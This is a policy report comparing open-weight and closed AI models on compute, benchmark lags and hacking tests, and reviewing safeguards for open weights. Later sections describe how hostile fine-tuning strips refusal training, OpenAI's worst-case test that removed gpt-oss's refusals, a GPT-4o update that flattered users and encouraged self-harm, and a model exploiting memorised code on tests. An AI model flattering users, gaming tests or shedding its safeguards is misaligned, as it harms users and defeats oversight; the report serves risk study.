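That shortfall is doubtful because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain, and arrived at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-sixtieth as much, though it rates its own estimate as low-precision.

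The hardware also makes the higher figure hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, and real training runs reach well under half that speed. The top model's compute therefore probably grew by between 80 and several hundred times, far less than 5,000.

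Putting Epoch's lower figure into the equation, with the coefficients unchanged, gives a different account of the same gain:

| Source of the gain, in log-odds | As published | With Epoch's compute figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Total (parts differ slightly from it through rounding) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

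GPT-4.5's strange inefficiency almost disappears, and compute accounts for about 60 per cent of the gain. It is still the largest part.

Anticipating doubts about closed models, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model that scored 73.2 per cent. They attribute 1.5 log-odds of its improvement over Llama 2 70B to compute. (Their table gives the total improvement as 2.5, but the two scores imply about 1.8.) The way they counted compute weakens this evidence. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. The study's figure of 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP is what the 6 × N × D rule gives for all 671 billion. With the 37 billion in use, the result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, only four times Llama 2's compute. Epoch AI likewise leaves DeepSeek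 V3 off its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Quadrupling compute corresponds to a gain of about 0.5 log-odds, roughly a quarter of DeepSeek V3's improvement. So OpenAI seems to have reached the top mainly by using more compute, while DeepSeek got most of the way there with better technique. Some of that technique may have been distillation from stronger models, which the regression cannot detect.

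The compute coefficient of 0.79 is also uncertain. Among the larger half of the big companies' models it is only 0.47, in which case a 5,000-fold increase in compute would add 1.7 log-odds instead of 2.9. But if the study overestimated the compute of the largest closed models, that error would make extra compute look less useful than it is, so the lower coefficient should not simply be combined with lower compute estimates.

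Two studies with other methods support the weaker claim that compute largely determines how capable a developer's models can be. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that models with a given amount of pre-training compute can reliably attain. On most tasks these scores rise smoothly with the logarithm of compute and barely change over time. The exception is mathematics, where the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that ability grows steadily with the logarithm of compute. It notes, however, that developers improved their algorithms while buying more chips, so the two are highly correlated and regressions struggle to separate their effects. The study therefore compares models from the same family, trained with the same recipe and different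 amounts of compute.

### What the companies keep to themselves

The regression does find that some companies get more out of their compute than others. The 61-fold advantage is Nvidia's over small developers, and Microsoft's is almost as large. DeepSeek's is only 2.3-fold, so the largest gap between two named companies, Nvidia and DeepSeek, is about 27-fold.

The study provides little evidence about the closed companies, which are the main subject of the shared-methods argument. By the same conversion, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers. However, the margins of error are so wide that these companies could have no advantage at all, and the compute figures behind the estimates are the least reliable in the data.

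Some of the advantage attributed to a company's technique also comes from compute. Mertens and colleagues treat distillation from a larger "teacher" model as part of the developer effect, while the 6 × N × D rule counts only the compute used to train the smaller model. A company that spends heavily on a teacher and then trains an excellent small model therefore looks very efficient, although a developer without the teacher could not do the same for the same money.

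Individual models vary widely even after the regression accounts for company and period. The 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles suggests that companies, even if they have secret methods, do not fully control how well a training run turns out, or that they design some models for purposes other than exams.

Technique makes the largest difference below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 used about 10²³·¹ FLOP to score 16.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0 per cent with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Shared progress and company techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. When small developers are included, the least compute needed to reach this level fell almost 8,000-fold. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described. If a dangerous task requires only a level of ability that older models had already reached, compute requirements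 will not prevent people from doing it for long.

### Why a published method helps a large developer more

A public method can be worth more to some users than to others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by comparing the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so anyone could adopt it.

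They trained small LSTMs and transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and measured the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token. They subtracted an estimate of the loss that is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. The transformer therefore saved more at harder targets, which take more compute to reach.

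Publishing a new design widens a company's lead over a university when loss falls faster with compute under the new design than under the old one. For each design, the avoidable loss follows a power law, *L* = *a* × *C*^(−α), where *C* is compute and a larger α means the loss falls faster. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.07 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one, and that the company has a thousand times as much compute as the university. The company's avoidable loss is then 1,000^(−0.07), or 62 per cent, of the university's with the old design, and 1,000^(−0.10), or 50 per cent, with the new one. Both build better models after the new design is published, but the company is further ahead.

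With the same exponents, the new design needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.07/0.10) to match what the old design achieves with compute *C*. The factor saved therefore grows in proportion to *C*^0.3, doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The same paper would give a company using 10²⁶ FLOP a saving factor about 63 times as large as that of a university using 10²⁰.

Most published improvements do not behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues also tested newer activation functions, normalisation, optimisers and other components, and each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Removing a group of these components from the transformer seemed to increase the compute needed by the same factor at every scale they tried, so a university benefits from such improvements as much as a company does.

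The other scale-dependent improvement they found was a better way to divide training compute between a bigger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 put too much into the network, and a 2022 paper corrected it. The mistake wasted a small share of the compute in small training runs and a larger share in large ones. At the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on their trend, the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while the switch to the transformer reduced it by a factor of 352. Together, all the improvements they reviewed reduced it about 3,360-fold at that scale, but perhaps only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

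The large numbers are extrapolated from models far smaller than any that companies sell, so a small error in the exponents would change them a lot. Somebody might also find better settings for large LSTMs, which hardly anyone has tried to train. The tests left out improvements in training data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 352.

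Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their own data by letting the compute coefficient change from one period to the next. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the rise was within the margin of error. The lack of a clear rise is only weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues, because developers had mostly switched to transformers before the data begin.

Scale-dependent methods are also hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that a technique may look modest or even harmful in small experiments and still be useful in large ones. A university could publish such a technique without knowing how useful it was, and only a developer with a very large cluster would find out. An official deciding which papers were dangerous would have the same difficulty.

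### What universities can train

University researchers write most of the papers on large general-purpose models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 such papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, of which 4,851 came from universities and 1,425 from companies. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the chips on which researchers train and run models. However, only a minority of papers disclosed the number, and authors who answered a survey had often used more than they had reported. Only 13 per cent of the papers dealt with pre-training, and these used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

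Universities build far fewer of the leading models than companies do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch's list of notable models, which Epoch selects for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited. Of the 95 models from 2025, companies built 87, universities built one, and the two collaborated on five. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that Epoch found no notable model from a university in 2024. The list is selective, and Epoch keeps adding older models to it, so a count of zero or one could change.

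In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) report that universities' share of the notable models that used the most compute for their time fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent by the early 2020s. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels) led by an academic team used less than 1 per cent of the compute of industry's largest. But it was a model of proteins, like AlphaFold, so its low compute use is not very reassuring.

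Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use. Typically they had four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting more. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, but the typical figure matches the one from the conference papers. Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long training would take on such equipment. With careful optimisation, four of Nvidia's A100 chips could train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, in 18 days, and a version with 6.9 billion weights in 170 days.

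At full rated speed, four A100s perform about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 18 days. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, is 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 11,000 times more. If the coefficient of 0.79 held over such a wide range, a model that scored 50 per cent with GPT-4's compute would score about 4 per cent with the university's, even with identical methods.

Public money can change this. One respondent mentioned a Swiss initiative to give universities H100 chips, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that it involved 10,000 of them. At 40 per cent of full speed, these chips could match GPT-4's training compute in about two months, but they would need more than three years to match the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch gives for xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators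 in two and a half years. In September 2026 the government awarded $35 million for a centre to run its permanent successor. An exemption for academic work would still apply if a government gave universities the chips to train large models.

### After March 2025

The newest of the 809 models date from March 2025. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, because nobody had published how much they used. With the ten included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning.

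Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, but thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, including experiments. The smaller final run therefore may not mean that better techniques reduced the compute OpenAI needed. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

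Final training runs take only part of such a budget. Epoch AI's ranges for chips, duration and price imply that the final run of GPT-4.5 cost between $0.13 billion and $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion even at the top end. (The spending figures come from documents for investors and include projections.) Much of the rest presumably paid for other models and experiments with techniques. A regression on final runs counts the results of those experiments as technique, even though a developer without the chips could not have run them.

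MMLU-Pro also does not measure how dangerous a model is. A model that answers more chemistry questions correctly is not necessarily better at helping someone make a weapon, and the exam does not test whether a model can break into a computer. Specialised abilities may depend on technique more than general knowledge does. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, shared progress was worth 11 times as much compute instead of 7.5. The gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. If targeted training improves hacking or biology skills in the same way, a developer with modest compute could be more dangerous than one would expect from its exam scores.

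### What this does to the shared-methods argument

These studies are mostly consistent with the claim that everyone uses the same methods, but they make that claim much less useful. Universities publish most of the papers while companies build nearly all the notable models, which would be unlikely if knowing the methods were enough. The claim that danger comes from the methods holds only if developers have equal compute or if the dangers don't grow with a model's ability. Universities plainly have less compute than companies, and it is hard to believe that more capable models wouldn't pose a greater risk of cyberattacks or of escaping their developer's control.

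These findings are not specific to closed companies, though. The regression has no term for whether a developer publishes its weights, and Nvidia and Microsoft, which had the highest estimated efficiency, published models openly during the period. The studies therefore strengthen the case for a compute threshold over a rule about openness, though it is uncertain how long compute will remain a good guide. Whether such a threshold would in practice apply only to closed companies depends on how close open-weight developers have come to them.

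## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones on general tests, and somewhat further behind on hacking tests. This lag determines how long a new ability stays with companies that can monitor its use. It also provides most of the available evidence about what open developers would do if a rule stopped the companies ahead of them.

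### How to compute a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

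Open models' lag behind closed models grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than lags averaged over time.

A lag in days is also different from the gap in score to the best model. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. The 93-day lag shows when closed models were at Kimi's level, but we won't know how long open developers need to reach 368 until one of them does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a similar example from June, on another Artificial Analysis index. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

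The lag also varies with the open developer's nationality. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 177 days behind, about three months further behind than Kimi.

### General ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores each time. It counted the closed model as not clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

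By this test the average lag was four months, or six if the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its margin of error ran from about 148 to 159, so under a lenient test it could count as level with considerably newer models.

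The average score gap between open and closed models was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11). GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by about 8 points. The estimate that open models lag by four months therefore looks generous to their developers.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. That average covers January 2023 to October 2025, while the newer one covers only five months, so the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open developers are falling further behind.

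Epoch AI's table also complicates the case for compute thresholds. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, slightly below GPT-5's score from almost six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, over eleven times as much, though it calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5. So a rule that made no distinction between open and closed models could still apply mainly to closed companies and miss open models of nearly the same ability.

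Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag, about 4.4 months, using different data. METR, a research organisation, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla, which argues for open AI, fitted trends to these estimates in September 2026. The length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

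The doubling time for open models was only 3.9 months. Open models are 0.8 doublings behind closed models and gain about 0.075 doublings on them each month, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued.

A similar extrapolation has already failed. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lags on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and projected that they would reach zero on that date. That day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different Artificial Analysis index.

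Such trends can break when a closed company finds a new way to improve its models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. According to SemiAnalysis, testers then switched to harder benchmarks and the gap reopened. DeepSeek's R1 reached o1-preview's level 130 days after o1-preview came out.

The lag also depends on the kind of work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for website coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China. On a benchmark of professional work, however, Mozilla puts Fable 5 ahead by 92 Elo points, which by the usual formula means graders would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time. Most of the results Mozilla collected come from the companies that sell the models.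 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Users wait longer for models they can run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

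### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in these skills. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

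AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight would usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

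The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

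AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than separate tasks. A model may also stop at a step because it cannot keep track of a long plan, even if it has the technical skill. Nobody defends the network, so completing the attack there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

The open models were cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Repeated runs would help if the model sometimes got through, but not if it always failed at the same step.

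AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

K3 did worse at ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code an attacker chooses on the target machine, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published K3's weights after the test.

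In August, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 built complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and limited its release to give defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models were now available to everyone else.

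By this comparison alone, the lag was about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag on Epoch AI's hacking index, where GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was also well short of the leaders. It succeeded in 12 per cent of its attempts on ExploitBench, whereas the closed models in the July test had reached the most serious outcome on about half of the flaws. The testers may have set up the models differently, so the exact gap is uncertain.

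An open model can be dangerous even if the leading closed models are more capable. In another test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, shows how quickly cyberattack abilities can spread. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of Irregular's simulated attacks. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed that summer. GLM-5.3 later completed three of the 13 attacks at least once.

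### Why the figures differ

| Test | Open models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's general index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch's general index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Length of tasks, on METR's data | Trend to September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI's 70 hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
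| AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December 2026 |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they use different benchmarks. Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, sometimes using the test questions themselves. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, indexes built mostly on public benchmarks understate the lag in real work.

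A related problem is that memorisation can inflate scores on hacking tests that use published software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports an experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so this inflation does not clearly favour either side.

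Testers also differ in elicitation, or how hard they try to get a model's best performance, for instance by improving prompts, adding tools or allowing more attempts. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also did not run them through their developers' own services, and faulty hosting elsewhere can lower a model's score.

Unreleased models bias the lag in the other direction. Researchers can only compare models they can test, and both Raschka and Epoch AI point out that closed companies may have better ones in-house. The public lag starts when a closed company releases a model, but the danger from internal use starts earlier. For someone worried about secrecy, the four-month lag is therefore a minimum.

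Despite these uncertainties, open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years on all of these measurements. The earlier example of a rival company with a fifth of the leader's compute had a seven-month delay, which is about right for hacking but rather long for general ability. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and by its estimates they have four to seven months before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

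### Distillation

Open developers may catch up quickly partly because closed models exist. They can distil a closed model by sending it many questions and training their own model on the correct answers, such as code that passes its tests.

Distillation can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. But those 2 billion tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pre-training, so the developer still needs a strong model of its own to start from. Distillation therefore cannot replace everything the closed company did.

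In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder. An American AI company and an American official both have an interest in explaining Chinese progress this way. Even if the accusations are true, we cannot infer from them how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation.

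According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation that Moonshot copied closed models. Closed companies block many requests for help with hacking, so copying their models would yield fewer useful answers about hacking than about ordinary programming. The lag is longer on hacking tests than on general ones, which fits this explanation. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and the two lags come from different tests and different models.

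GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation, because few people had access to Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench within about four months. Z.AI might have learned from other closed models, since AISI saw a similar jump in hacking ability in GPT-5.5, also from April. Or it might have used its own training methods.

Followers can also benefit from closed companies without training on their models' answers. A successful product shows which line of research works, so followers can avoid some failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1-preview, other developers knew that training models to reason at length was worthwhile, although OpenAI had not published its method. Blocking distillation would not stop followers from learning this way.

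### If a rule stopped only the closed developers

A government could stop closed companies from training stronger models but let open developers carry on. One prediction is that open progress would then slow too, because open developers would have nobody to follow. Another is that they would catch up within months and then take the lead, with models that anyone can download.

A simple model shows why both predictions fit the lag data. Suppose the best closed models gain one point a month on Epoch's general index, roughly the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and the best open models stay 8 points behind. Let *a* be the number of points a month that open developers would gain alone, and suppose that following closed models adds *k* points a month for each point of the gap. The gap stays at 8 points if *a* + 8*k* = 1, so *k* = (1 − *a*)/8. Every value of *a* from 0 to 1, with the matching *k*, produces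 the same steady lag.

Now suppose the rule freezes the closed models at their current level but leaves them on sale. As long as open developers make some progress of their own and some by following, they catch up after ln(1/*a*)/*k* months and then continue at pace *a*. Without the rule, the best open model would be 28 points above the current closed level after three years. With it, the results are as follows:

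| Points a month that open developers gain alone | Time to catch up | Best open model after three years, compared with the frozen closed level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 months | 28 points higher |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 20 points higher |
| 0.25 | 15 months | 5 points higher |
| 0 | Never quite | About level |

The rule does not slow open progress in the first case and eventually stops it in the last. In all four cases, open developers reach or almost reach the level that closed companies had when the rule began. A selective restriction could therefore delay new abilities, but probably could not keep existing ones from spreading.

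The model leaves out how people would react to the rule. Customers, investors and researchers might move from closed companies to open developers, which would raise *a*. A closed company might also publish its weights to qualify for the exemption. The most capable models would then be downloadable without anyone having to catch up. But the leading open developers might stop publishing. The Wire China suggests that China may now need to limit the openness of its models, even though openness has suited its government and AI industry so far.

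An American restriction on American companies would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI, whether or not it exempted open models. The exemption would mainly free American open developers such as Amazon, which in December were about six months behind. A government that wanted to slow the whole field would need Chinese cooperation, even if it tightened the rule for American open developers.

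Lag data can contradict the claims that open models are years behind or that they had caught up by December 2026. It cannot determine the value of *a*, because closed companies were ahead for the whole period it covers. A better test would measure how fast open models improve in a field where closed companies release nothing new for a year. The limited release of Mythos Preview came close to such a test, but other closed companies kept releasing models that Z.AI could use and learn from.

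## Controlled tests of safeguards and of help to misusers

A benchmark score measures what a model can do when nothing blocks the user. A criminal may first have to get past safeguards, and the model may then add little to what a search engine offers. To measure how much openness matters, researchers would give the same model to one group of would-be attackers through a monitored service, to a second group as a download, and to a third group not at all.

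Suppose that a share *p*₀ of attackers succeed without the model, a share *p*₁ succeed with its full help, and a share *s* of those who use the closed service get past its safeguards. The share of attackers who succeed is then *p*₀ + *s*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) with the closed version and *p*₁ with the open version, provided they can run it. Open release therefore adds (1 − *s*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀) to the share who succeed. For illustration, if *p*₀ is 6 per cent, *p*₁ is 12 per cent and *s* is 20 per cent, then 7.2 per cent succeed with the closed version and 12 per cent with the open one. Open release adds nothing if the safeguards stop nobody or if the model gives attackers no real help.

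Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins and test safeguards separately from how much a model helps misusers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) lists three main methods: automated assessments, red-teaming (in which experts play the attacker) and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people. Each method depends on assumptions about the attacker, since a safeguard that stops a lone novice may not stop a funded team with more time. Developers often leave these assumptions unstated. Zhang wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins.

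### Which safeguards survive publication

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines which safeguards a developer can still rely on once anyone can download a model's weights. Users can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring, but safeguards trained into the weights remain until someone alters them.

| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
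| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | Users can leave them out |
| Customer checks, monitoring and bans | The provider applies them to everyone | A hosting company can apply them, but only to its own customers |
| Labels that mark content as AI-made | The provider can add them | Users can generate content without them |
| Trained refusals | They hold until someone gets around them | Further training removes them |
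| Training data without dangerous material | Works to varying degrees | Lasts longest, though it does not always work |
| Repair or withdrawal | Reaches every user at once | Old copies remain in use |

Two of OpenAI's models illustrate the last row. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

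Refusals are fragile even when developers try to strengthen them. Dozens of steps of hostile training undo ordinary safety training and methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Inventors of tougher methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other people test them, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. (A step can include many examples, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

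Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers. They add that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because they are monitored. One developer's open release could therefore weaken another company's safeguards.

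Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, because an attacker has to train the model on the missing material. Several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way. One team used less than 1 per cent of the model's training compute for the filtering, but also removed many harmless documents. The approach works best for whole fields of science and poorly for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Its value against hacking is uncertain, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model that can search the web may also find some of what its developer left out.

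A developer can also keep a closed model's safeguards temporarily by first offering the model through a service, then publishing the weights later if monitoring turns up nothing alarming. Casper and colleagues call this staged deployment. An open developer could comply with a law that required staged deployment, but not with one that required permanent monitoring.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

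Developers of open models have usually reported how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. This is weak evidence of how the model will respond once an attacker has altered it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI altered the company's gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, then tested it. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

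The team cut the model's refusal rate to close to zero without making it less capable, then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It compared the altered versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, using a version of o3 without refusals for biology. It also compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

The alteration made a large difference on some biology tests. One requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the expert baseline is about 20 per cent. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat that baseline. But it stayed below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

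The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because of general faults such as wasting time or giving up too soon. Every version scored below o3. No model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws in private, but would risk discovery on a live system.

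Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not substantially advance what people could already do. The altered gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

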